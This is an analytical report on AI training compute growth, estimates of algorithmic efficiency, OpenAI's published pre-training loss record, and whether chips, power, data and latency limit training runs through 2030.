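Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were multiplying post-training compute by ten every four months, and at that rate it would soon match pre-training compute. After that, any further increase in post-training would raise the run's total compute. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

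### The largest run by late 2026

The prediction about GPT-6 seems to have come true. Parekh (2026), in the October newsletter post *AI*, cites New York Times figures of 18 quintillion calculations for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10^27) for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Parekh says this is a fifty-million-fold increase, which implies about 9 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. That is the largest published estimate for any run by late 2026 and nearly twice Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4.

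The 2025 report projected training runs using roughly 100 times GPT-4's compute, or 2 × 10^27 FLOP, by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra used about 45 times GPT-4's compute. Another passage in the report uses the most compute-intensive models of 2023 as the base, the largest of which was Gemini Ultra. This raises the projection to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than five times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. Even the Interim report's lower figure of 40 times the largest existing models comes to 2 × 10^27 FLOP with Gemini Ultra as the base.

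Since GPT-4's release in March 2023, the compute used in the largest known training run has grown by about 3x a year, which is below all of Sevilla and Roldán's central estimates. But the shortfall against the projection of 2 × 10^27 FLOP is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If that estimate is accurate only to within a factor of three, the margin Epoch AI allows for its best-documented models, the true figure could be anywhere from 3 × 10^26 to nearly 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

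A lack of machines does not explain the gap. As far as outsiders know, developers chose to use their chips in other ways. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 every month. A developer using the whole site could have trained a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in under five months. Lee expected a larger site, Colossus 2, to more than double this capacity by the end of 2026.

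The slower growth since 2023 affects some projections for 2030 more than others. To meet the 10,000x projection of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by mid-2030, the largest run would have to grow by a little over 4x a year from GPT-6 Astra in the autumn of 2026. That is about the historical rate, so the projection is still within reach, but the rate required from Grok 4 was below the historical one. The 3,000x projection, which is counted from Grok 4, would now require growth of about 7x a year.

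Anthropic's figures are further from the trend. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. The figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) noted on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. These models therefore used at most five times as much compute as GPT-4, more than three and a half years after it. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic was describing most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so its largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Even so, Anthropic was advancing the state of the art with some models that used a fifth of Grok 4's compute or less.

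### Whether the largest run is still the right quantity

The size of the largest training run is still useful for judging feasibility, but it has become a poor guide to how capable the best models will be, and it covers only a small part of the compute developers use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-4.5's training run probably cost somewhat less than Grok 4's $500 million, and so less than a tenth of a year's research budget. Most of the rest went to experiments. GPT-5 therefore probably used more total compute than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

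One alternative is to measure all the compute a developer uses. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated this total for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the estimates cover both research and inference. They count the chips a developer uses rather than those it owns, because several developers rent most of their chips. These totals would have kept rising through the GPT-5 dip. They match evidence about data centres and chip sales better, but they do not give the size of any one training run.

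In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for measuring the result of pre-training instead of the input. He proposed that companies compare their models' pre-training loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own record of this loss, measured on text from the company's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss in this record, also called the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

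No one would have expected this from the estimates of run size. The known record less than doubled between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, and scaling laws predict that each further increase in compute reduces loss by less. Either OpenAI's methods improved a great deal or its runs grew faster than outsiders think. The commenter gw suggests a mixture of both. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then in early 2026 solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research and began to use chips it already had. gw offers this as the default explanation, without claiming to know that it is true. If it is right, part of the acceleration is a one-off catch-up.

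Loss also has weaknesses as a measure. It captures the combined gains from larger runs and better methods, but as Kaplan points out, it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which gave recent models much of their ability in science and coding. Companies can compare their losses only if they measure them on the same text. And forecasters who want to know whether there will be enough electricity in 2030 must assume how efficient the methods will be before they can convert a loss into a number of chips.

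### What developers do not disclose

Epoch AI's database has the largest gaps in the data that the reports' conclusions depend on most. It records the number of chips for 23% of its models, the training time for 15% and the most useful measure of utilisation for 2%. Estimates of how much of the growth in training compute came from more chips, longer runs and faster chips therefore rely on the minority of developers who published such details, and few of the leading companies still do.

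Post-training makes it particularly hard for outsiders to estimate training compute. They could ignore it when it took a hundredth of the compute, but now a developer that describes its pre-training in full may still be leaving out a large share of the run. The total is also uncertain when a large model has generated training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI leaves open whether the larger model's compute should count. If it does, some models that seem to have needed little compute in fact needed a lot.

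Errors are likely in both directions. Estimates from benchmark scores are too high when a developer has become more efficient than its peers, as Anthropic may have. If the estimates for known models are right, the record for the largest run can be too low but not too high, because outsiders cannot count undisclosed runs or unreleased models. The 2 × 10^27 FLOP run that the 2025 report projected for the end of 2026 may already have taken place.

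## Statistical estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Models have improved through gains in algorithmic efficiency as well as larger training runs. Analysts cannot count these gains as they count chips, so they infer them from the performance of models of different ages and sizes. The reports' central estimate of about 3x a year comes from one such study. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared models published between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months.

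### The study behind the 3x figure

Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, collected results for more than 400 language models, each tested on one of three standard bodies of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and the third Penn Treebank. They took most of the results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The analysis required each model's loss, publication date, number of parameters and number of training tokens, which they had for 231 models. They then used at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 of these.

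An old and a new model with the same loss would show the gain in efficiency directly, but such pairs are rare. Ho and colleagues instead fitted one formula to all the models. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let each parameter (N) and each training token (D) become more useful over time:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

Y is the model's publication date, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress. The "effective" sizes N_eff and D_eff replace N and D in the scaling law. If a is 0.5, for example, one parameter in a 2023 model is equivalent to 1.65 parameters in a 2022 model. The fitted rates and constants are those that best reproduce the recorded losses. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two kinds of progress multiply. If the parameters and tokens needed each halve every 16 months, the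 compute needed halves every eight months.

The paper's preferred version of the formula gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 1.43 halvings a year, and 2^1.43 is about 2.7, which rounds to the reports' 3x. The ends of the interval convert to 1.8x and 6.3x a year, which round to the 2026 report's range of 2x to 6x.

That interval depends on the preferred formula being correct. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 formulas and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best barely changes the central estimate, to 7.8 months, but widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, which is equivalent to efficiency growing between 256x and 1.6x a year. The data do little to rule out fast rates, although 256-fold growth every year for a decade is implausible.

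Newer models are usually larger too, so a statistical fit can attribute gains from more compute to better methods. According to a 2025 critique by Whitfill that later researchers cite, correcting for this might cut the estimated total gain about tenfold, which would lower the yearly rate to roughly 2.3x. The formula also cannot distinguish better methods from better training text, so "algorithmic" efficiency here includes cleaner data. It leaves out everything that happens after pre-training.

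The data end in 2023, so the 3x figure is an average over the preceding decade and only weak evidence of the rate since then. Ho and colleagues checked whether progress had sped up by comparing the rates before and after various dates. They found a pronounced difference only when they split the data at the start of 2017, and they had too few models to detect a smaller change.

### What the range implies for 2030

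The 2026 report's 10- to 100-fold reduction in compute by 2030 fits the low and central rates but not the 6x a year that Bengio and colleagues link it to. The table compounds each rate over four years, and the resulting figures do not come from the 2026 report.

| Efficiency growth per year | Compute needed halves every | Reduction over four years | A run of 10^26 FLOP shrinks to |
|---|---|---|---|
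| 2x | 12 months | 16 times | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 81 times | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6x | 4.6 months | 1,296 times | 8 × 10^22 FLOP |

If algorithmic efficiency improved 6x a year from February 2026, developers would need a tenth of the compute to train an equally capable model by mid-2027, and a hundredth by autumn 2028. By 2030, they could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using less than 10^23 FLOP, the EU's yardstick for a general-purpose model.

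It is unclear whether a run could shrink that far. Ho and colleagues write that their results give no compelling evidence that very small models trained with every modern method could match much larger ones.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is a training run's physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods relative to a base year. If physical compute grows 4x a year and efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 12x a year, or about 21,000-fold in four years.

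Ho and colleagues made the same calculation for 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over that period and efficiency about 22,000-fold, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, larger training runs account for a little under two-thirds of that growth. In a separate calculation, compute accounts for 60% to 95% of the reduction in the models' loss, and algorithms account for the rest.

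The 22,000x figure is an extrapolation from the yearly rate. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000x in their data, and had little reason to expect one, since nobody in 2014 trained a language model with the compute of 2023. Multiplying the two growth rates therefore assumes that new methods help small and large training runs equally. If they don't, the figures cannot show how efficiency would change if compute stopped growing.

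### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000x by experiment. They trained small models with and without innovations such as newer optimisers, and measured the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations gave less than a 2x gain. The baseline was an LSTM, a type of network common in language modelling before the Transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models build on. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer, gave a 7.9x gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7x, so the innovations partly overlap. Adding published estimates for other improvements, including better data, brought the total to 76x, about 1/290 of the 22,000x.

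Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, and estimated that switching to an early form of Transformer gives a 352x efficiency gain at that scale. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers should train smaller models on more data, which contributes a further 3.7x and also matters more in larger runs. Innovations that help equally at every size contribute only 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1x a year.

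They say this leaves a 6.5x gap to the earlier estimate. The gap is actually wider, because the 22,000x covers the period from 2014. At 2.83x a year, the rate they attribute to Ho and colleagues, eleven years of progress would come to about 93,000x. The yearly rates, 2.1x and 2.8x, are fairer to compare, and 2.1x is well inside the original confidence interval.

The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and a slight error in the LSTM's rate of improvement would greatly change the result at 2023 scale. Gundlach and colleagues also found little published work on how best to scale up LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The claim that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported than the 352x figure, because they saw the growth within their own experiments and earlier work on speech models had found the same pattern.

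If the advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year as training runs grow, even without new inventions, but relative to an ordinary Transformer it stays constant at 2x.

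The 63% efficiency gain assumes that physical compute grows 4.1x a year. By the same relationship, 2x growth would yield a gain of only about 27%, and no growth would yield no gain. The 12x figure for effective compute is therefore unreliable for forecasting a slowdown, because a shortage of chips or money that halved the growth of physical compute would also reduce the growth of measured efficiency.

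Compute also affects which innovations researchers find. A method that improves only large training runs can look useless in a small experiment, so a developer may need a large, expensive test to notice it. Experiments already use most of the leading developers' research compute, and a compute shortage would leave less for such tests.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress at a fixed, small scale. They trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different data. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold, and better models raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to about 44x in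 six years, or 1.9x a year.

That is close to the low end of the reports' range, but it does not mean that model research mattered little. Patel and Han argue that this research mainly helped by making very large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable across many chips. A test at 10^19 FLOP is too small to measure that benefit. Patel and Han also expect careful data selection to help large models less, because large models have the capacity to learn from text of mixed quality.

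### Replies to the evidence on scale

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that scale matters but offers another explanation of why.

The September 2026 paper contrasts two formulas. In the usual one, C = A × T, a model's capability C is the quality of its algorithms A times its training compute T. The other, C = min(A, T) × T, is an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. Under this second formula, if A is 100 and T is 10, C is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves C at 100, while doubling T raises it to 400.

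But researchers may have favored large-scale methods because compute was growing and they expected ever larger runs. If runs stopped growing, researchers could look for methods that work at a constant size, and past data would then understate what they could find.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the problem is small when companies measure progress over short periods. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have grown by about 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, the company should test the 2026 methods at 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5x.

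This is a reasonable defence of year-on-year comparisons within a company, though the size of the correction is a guess until companies publish such tests. It is a much weaker defence of the reports' estimate of 3x a year, which comes from a decade of data that begins with LSTMs and similar networks. The 3x rate is plausible for the largest runs while compute keeps growing, but about 2x a year is better supported for a developer whose compute stays small.

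None of these estimates covers all recent progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it required more inference. Davidson mentions rumours of efficiency gains of 10x a year inside AI companies.

### OpenAI's record of pre-training loss

The loss record that Pachocki published covers 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, tested on code that the company had kept out of training. It gave outsiders their first detailed look at a leading developer's recent progress in pre-training. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

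GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics reached about 0.76. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

Cotra and Denain calculated the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to these data, with a bend in February 2026. The earlier line is almost flat. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years before, and that the steady improvement began with GPT-5.3. The sevenfold figure therefore compares a period of fast improvement with one of almost no improvement at one company.

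Over the longer period from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by a more modest average of just over 0.04 a year, about twice the slow rate. This average is the better guide to the pace of research if the jump was a delayed catch-up, as gw proposes. In support, gw cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research producing results all at once.

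To convert the fall in loss into a gain in efficiency, analysts would need to know how much compute each model used and how far extra compute lowers the loss on this code when methods stay the same. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training FLOP.

The estimate of efficiency growth depends heavily on how much a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss, as two invented values show. If it lowers the loss by 0.1, a fall of 0.156 in a year equals a 36-fold rise in effective compute, and if physical compute grew 4x, efficiency grew 9x. If it lowers the loss by only 0.05, the same fall equals a 1,300-fold rise, and with the same growth in physical compute, efficiency grew more than 300x. The published record is not enough to determine which value is closer to the truth, so it neither confirms nor refutes the reports' range of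 2x to 6x.

Part of the curve's shape may also come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the figures might not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they were. That could help explain the flat stretch, but not the fall in 2026 unless the way of dividing text had changed again. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges its test sample is small.

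Ord also objected that newer models train more on code, which would lower their loss on code without making them better in general. Ivanov tested a related point in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* by comparing 19 open-weight reasoning models' loss on code, web text and other material with their scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The choice of text made little difference to the result, which is somewhat reassuring, although OpenAI's models could behave differently.

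Ivanov's main finding is that among models with the same pre-training loss, newer ones still scored higher, by about 6.9 points a year on the index. That is 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Even a perfect measure of pre-training efficiency would therefore miss a large part of the progress in these models.

Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pre-training could conceivably arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027. If they did, a rate of efficiency improvement estimated from data before 2023 would be a poor predictor of efficiency in 2030. OpenAI could show whether efficiency gains have already sped up by training one model with its 2025 methods and another with its 2026 methods, using equal compute, and publishing both losses.

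## A model of physical limits, with its estimates for chips and latency

To judge whether there will be enough chips, power and data for developers to keep scaling up training, the 2025 and 2026 reports rely on *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), a study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI. They estimated how much of each input would be available in 2030 and the largest training run that amount would allow. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would likely be feasible by the end of the decade.

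### From supplies to a largest run

The study covers four possible limits: power, chips, data and latency (the unavoidable delays in computing steps that must happen one after another). For power and chips, Sevilla and colleagues projected total supply from industry plans and forecasts. Rival companies and inference will take much of that supply, so they assumed one developer could put only about 10% to 40% of it into a single run. They assumed the run would last two to nine months, and multiplied by the chips' speed and utilisation to get FLOP.

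Data doesn't have to be divided among developers in this way, because many of them can train on the same text. To convert data into compute, the researchers used a rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, 20 training tokens per parameter. Under that rule, compute grows with the square of the data, so a 50-fold range in the data supply becomes a roughly 2,500-fold range in FLOP.

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so the model is a simulation that combines random values for each of them. Sevilla and colleagues chose the low, middle and high values from published evidence and "our own guesses and intuitions". They also linked inputs that should move together. In the simulation, slower chip progress usually comes with longer training runs, because a developer then loses less by keeping its existing chips.

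The table gives their results as 80% intervals, with a 10% chance that the limit falls below the interval and a 10% chance that it falls above.

| Limit | Assumed conditions in 2030 | Largest run allowed (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
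| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | delays of 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

The limit that allows the smallest training run determines what is feasible. Sevilla and colleagues expected power to bind first and chips second, and estimated that the combined limits would allow a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. But they thought power might be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and new chip factories need enormous investments and highly specialised workers. A developer that planned several years ahead and paid for its own power stations might therefore run short of chips first.

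Growth of 4.1x a year from the largest runs of 2024 would lead to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, which is the most that the combined central estimate allows. The power range extends down to a tenth of that. Sevilla and colleagues call a run of this size "very likely" possible in one passage and only "likely" in another. "Likely" fits their ranges better, and Bengio used it in the 2025 report. In a follow-up, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI again judged that the trends could continue, and listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons why they might not.

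### Why packaging and memory limit chip production

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply them with data. Advanced packaging mounts both on a base with thousands of very fine wires. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, does this with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

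In 2024, packaging and HBM held back production, rather than the supply of silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into dies. One wafer yields about 28 dies for H100s, so the two million H100s that analysts expected that year would need about 71,000 wafers. Sevilla and colleagues put this at roughly 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips. CoWoS packaging capacity was much tighter. TSMC was expanding it from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 by the end of 2024, and planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. HBM was almost sold out until 2026, and SK Hynix, the leading maker, expected demand to rise by 60% a year.

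Based on these plans, they assumed that output of AI dies would grow by 30% to 100% a year. Over six years, the low rate means about 5-fold growth and the high rate 64-fold, which is a main reason the final range is so wide. They also assumed that new chips would get 44% faster each year. They expected output of TSMC's most advanced wafers to grow by only 5% to 20% a year, which could eventually cause a shortage but hardly mattered in the model before 2030. If TSMC gave all of its advanced capacity to AI chips, the chip limit would rise to between 10^30 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Apple came close to that kind of dominance in 2023, when it took about 90% of TSMC's newest generation of wafers.

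To estimate one developer's share, Sevilla and colleagues looked at who owned AI chips at the start of 2024. Google had the most, about a third of the world total, with 0.4 to 1.4 million H100 equivalents out of 1.5 to 3.5 million. They assumed that a company could use 80% of its chips for training. If running last year's models takes as much compute as training them did, and training compute grows 4x a year, then training takes four times as much compute as inference, or 80% of the total. Multiplying a third by 80% gives a central estimate of 26%, with a range of 16% to 40%.

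On the middle path, one run in 2030 could use 100 million H100 equivalents. Each performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in an 8-bit number format, twice the speed of the 16-bit format that developers have mostly used. At 40% utilisation for 130 days (11.2 million seconds), the run would total 100 million × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 11.2 million, or 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

The study's central estimate for chips is 45,000 times GPT-4's compute, but the reports give the limit as 100,000 times. The larger figure, 2 × 10^30 FLOP, is within the study's range, about three-quarters of the way up on a logarithmic scale. If the simulated results are roughly symmetric around the middle on that scale and thin out towards the ends, the study implies a chance of a little under 30% that chip supply would allow a run that large. Readers of the reports could easily mistake the larger figure for the central estimate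 and think the study found that chips would allow more than twice as much compute as it did.

The study also uses 100 million chips as the world supply needed for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Such a run needs almost 20 million H100 equivalents, so the world needs about 100 million if one developer can get a fifth of the supply. The central forecast for world supply is much higher. If the 100 million chips available for one run are 26% of the total, the world would have about 385 million.

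### Chip output since 2024

So far, production has kept up with the study's assumptions. The study assumes that die output grows 30% to 100% a year and that chips get 44% faster each year, so new computing capacity would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

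By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100 equivalents, three times as many as a year earlier. In a 2026 analysis of the Chinese chip designer Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship 23 million during 2026, more than that total. Google's TPU chips add a substantial amount. Broadcom, which helps design them, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

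At these rates, the world would soon have the 100 million chips that the on-trend run requires. If Nvidia kept shipping 23 million a year and every other company stopped, the total would pass 100 million in mid-2029. Sevilla and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this supply would take "a vast expansion of GPU production". Their central forecast of 385 million by the end of 2030 requires yearly additions to grow about 1.6x a year from their 2025 level. If growth stayed at 2.5x, the total would reach 385 million in early 2029. These calculations ignore chips wearing out and assume that buyers keep paying.

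The supply may be somewhat smaller than it looks, for two reasons. Chips take time to install, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were operating at the end of 2025, 20% to 40% below the number sold. The 2024 model appears to count chips as soon as manufacturers make them. The unit is also crude. As Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains, an H100 equivalent reflects only a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations and leaves out memory and networking, which largely determine how much of that peak a very large run achieves.

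Sales figures also show only that packaging and memory both expanded fast enough, not how much spare capacity either has left. Nvidia's growth now comes mainly from bigger and better chips. Its unit sales will rise by less than a third in 2026, from 4.5 million to 5.9 million, but the average chip is equal to almost four H100s. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans to enlarge its biggest packages from 5.5 times the maximum area of a single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. A larger package takes up more of each packaging wafer and usually holds more memory, so this kind of growth is still limited by packaging and memory capacity.

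### Huawei and export controls

Huawei does face a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so Huawei depends heavily on Chinese manufacturers. SMIC, China's leading foundry, can probably make enough logic dies. SemiAnalysis forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC's capacity would stop being the bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend chips, since millions of dies a month would take at most 20,000 wafers. HBM is much scarcer. Half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 use a slower kind of memory instead, and much of the rest depends on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

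Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100 equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. With only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This supports the 2024 study's view that memory can hold back chip production even when silicon is plentiful. It is weaker evidence about Nvidia, whose suppliers are the world's leading memory makers.

The effects of the shortage are visible at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites. Its 81,000 H100 equivalents are 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In theory, the site could complete a run of about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 130 days, somewhat more compute than Grok 4 took, though Huawei's less mature software would probably reduce the total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100 equivalents there by early 2028. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP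 would need well over 100 times that number.

Export controls therefore affect who could carry out such a run more than whether it could happen at all. Customs records suggest that since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the total, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely through cloud services.

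Looser controls would change those shares but have little effect on the world supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the shipment would equal about 13% of Nvidia's output for the year. Other buyers would notice the loss, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in the 2030 forecast.

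### The share one developer can use

The assumption that a single developer could put 10% to 40% of the world's chips into one run has held up less well. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute for research, training and inference combined. Its share was smaller a year earlier. If OpenAI had given 80% of its chips to one run, that run would have had 8% to 12% of the world's total, which is around the bottom of the assumed range and less than half of the central estimate of 26%.

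The problem is that Sevilla and colleagues based the share on who owned the chips. Google still owns the most, about a quarter of the world's total according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That is within the 20% to 50% that Sevilla and colleagues allowed for the largest owner. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, much of it for outside customers, and recommendation systems and other services use part of the rest. Google DeepMind probably had less than half of the company's chips, so no more than about an eighth of the world's.

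Using 80% of a company's chips for one training run would also be a drastic change. Final training runs take up a minority of spending on research compute, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Inference needs chips too, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that in May 2026 demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A developer that set aside four-fifths of its chips for four months would have to stop most experiments and turn away paying customers. This is technically feasible, but no leading developer is known to have done it.

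A developer with a smaller share of the world's chips could still complete the on-trend run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP if the world supply is 385 million H100 equivalents. A 12% share would provide 46 million of them, enough for 4 × 10^29 FLOP in 130 days, and the on-trend run needs only about 6%. At the low end of the chip forecast, though, the world would have about 77 million H100 equivalents, and a developer would need almost 30% of them for the same run.

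AI companies' shares of the world's computing power may also rise. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and keep growing a third faster than the total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could expand only as fast as the industry produced chips.

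Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, on 16,000 H100s, about 0.5% to 1% of the world's AI chips at the start of that year. Raising that share to 26% would allow training runs at least 25 times as large without any growth in chip supply, but a developer can do this only once. This one-time increase helps explain how the study found room for training compute to grow 4x a year when chip capacity grows much more slowly. Because the increase can't be repeated, it is also a good reason to expect slower growth after 2030.

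### The latency wall

Even with unlimited chips, a developer could not finish a training run of any size in a few months, because part of the work has to happen in order. A model is a stack of layers, each of which needs the output of the layer before. The computer passes a batch of training data forwards through the stack, then works backwards to find out how to adjust the weights. It can start the next batch only after making the adjustment. The shortest possible run is therefore:

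minimum time = delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

The latency wall is the size of run at which this minimum reaches the longest time a developer would accept.

Sevilla and colleagues first worked out the delay inside a single server with eight linked chips. The basic operation in each layer is a matrix multiplication, which takes at least 4.5 microseconds however small the matrices are. Combining the results from several chips takes another 9.2 microseconds, for a total of 13.7. Each layer has four multiplications in a row, and a batch passes through it in both directions, so the delay per layer is 8 × 13.7, or about 110 microseconds.

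That is negligible for today's models, but larger models have more layers and need more training data, and both make the training run longer. The number of layers grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters, and the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

Developers can compensate with larger batches, which reduce the number of steps. Each batch gives an estimate of the best adjustment to the weights, and more data makes the estimate less noisy. Beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, the estimate is already so good that further data adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use an approximation from earlier research for the reduction in loss from one step:

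ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_crit/b)

Here b is the batch size, b_crit is the critical batch size and ΔL_max is the reduction that a perfect estimate would give. A batch a tenth of the critical size achieves 9% of this maximum, and doubling it achieves 17%, so nearly all the extra data is useful. A batch at the critical size achieves 50%, and doubling it achieves only 67%, so twice the computation produces a third more progress.

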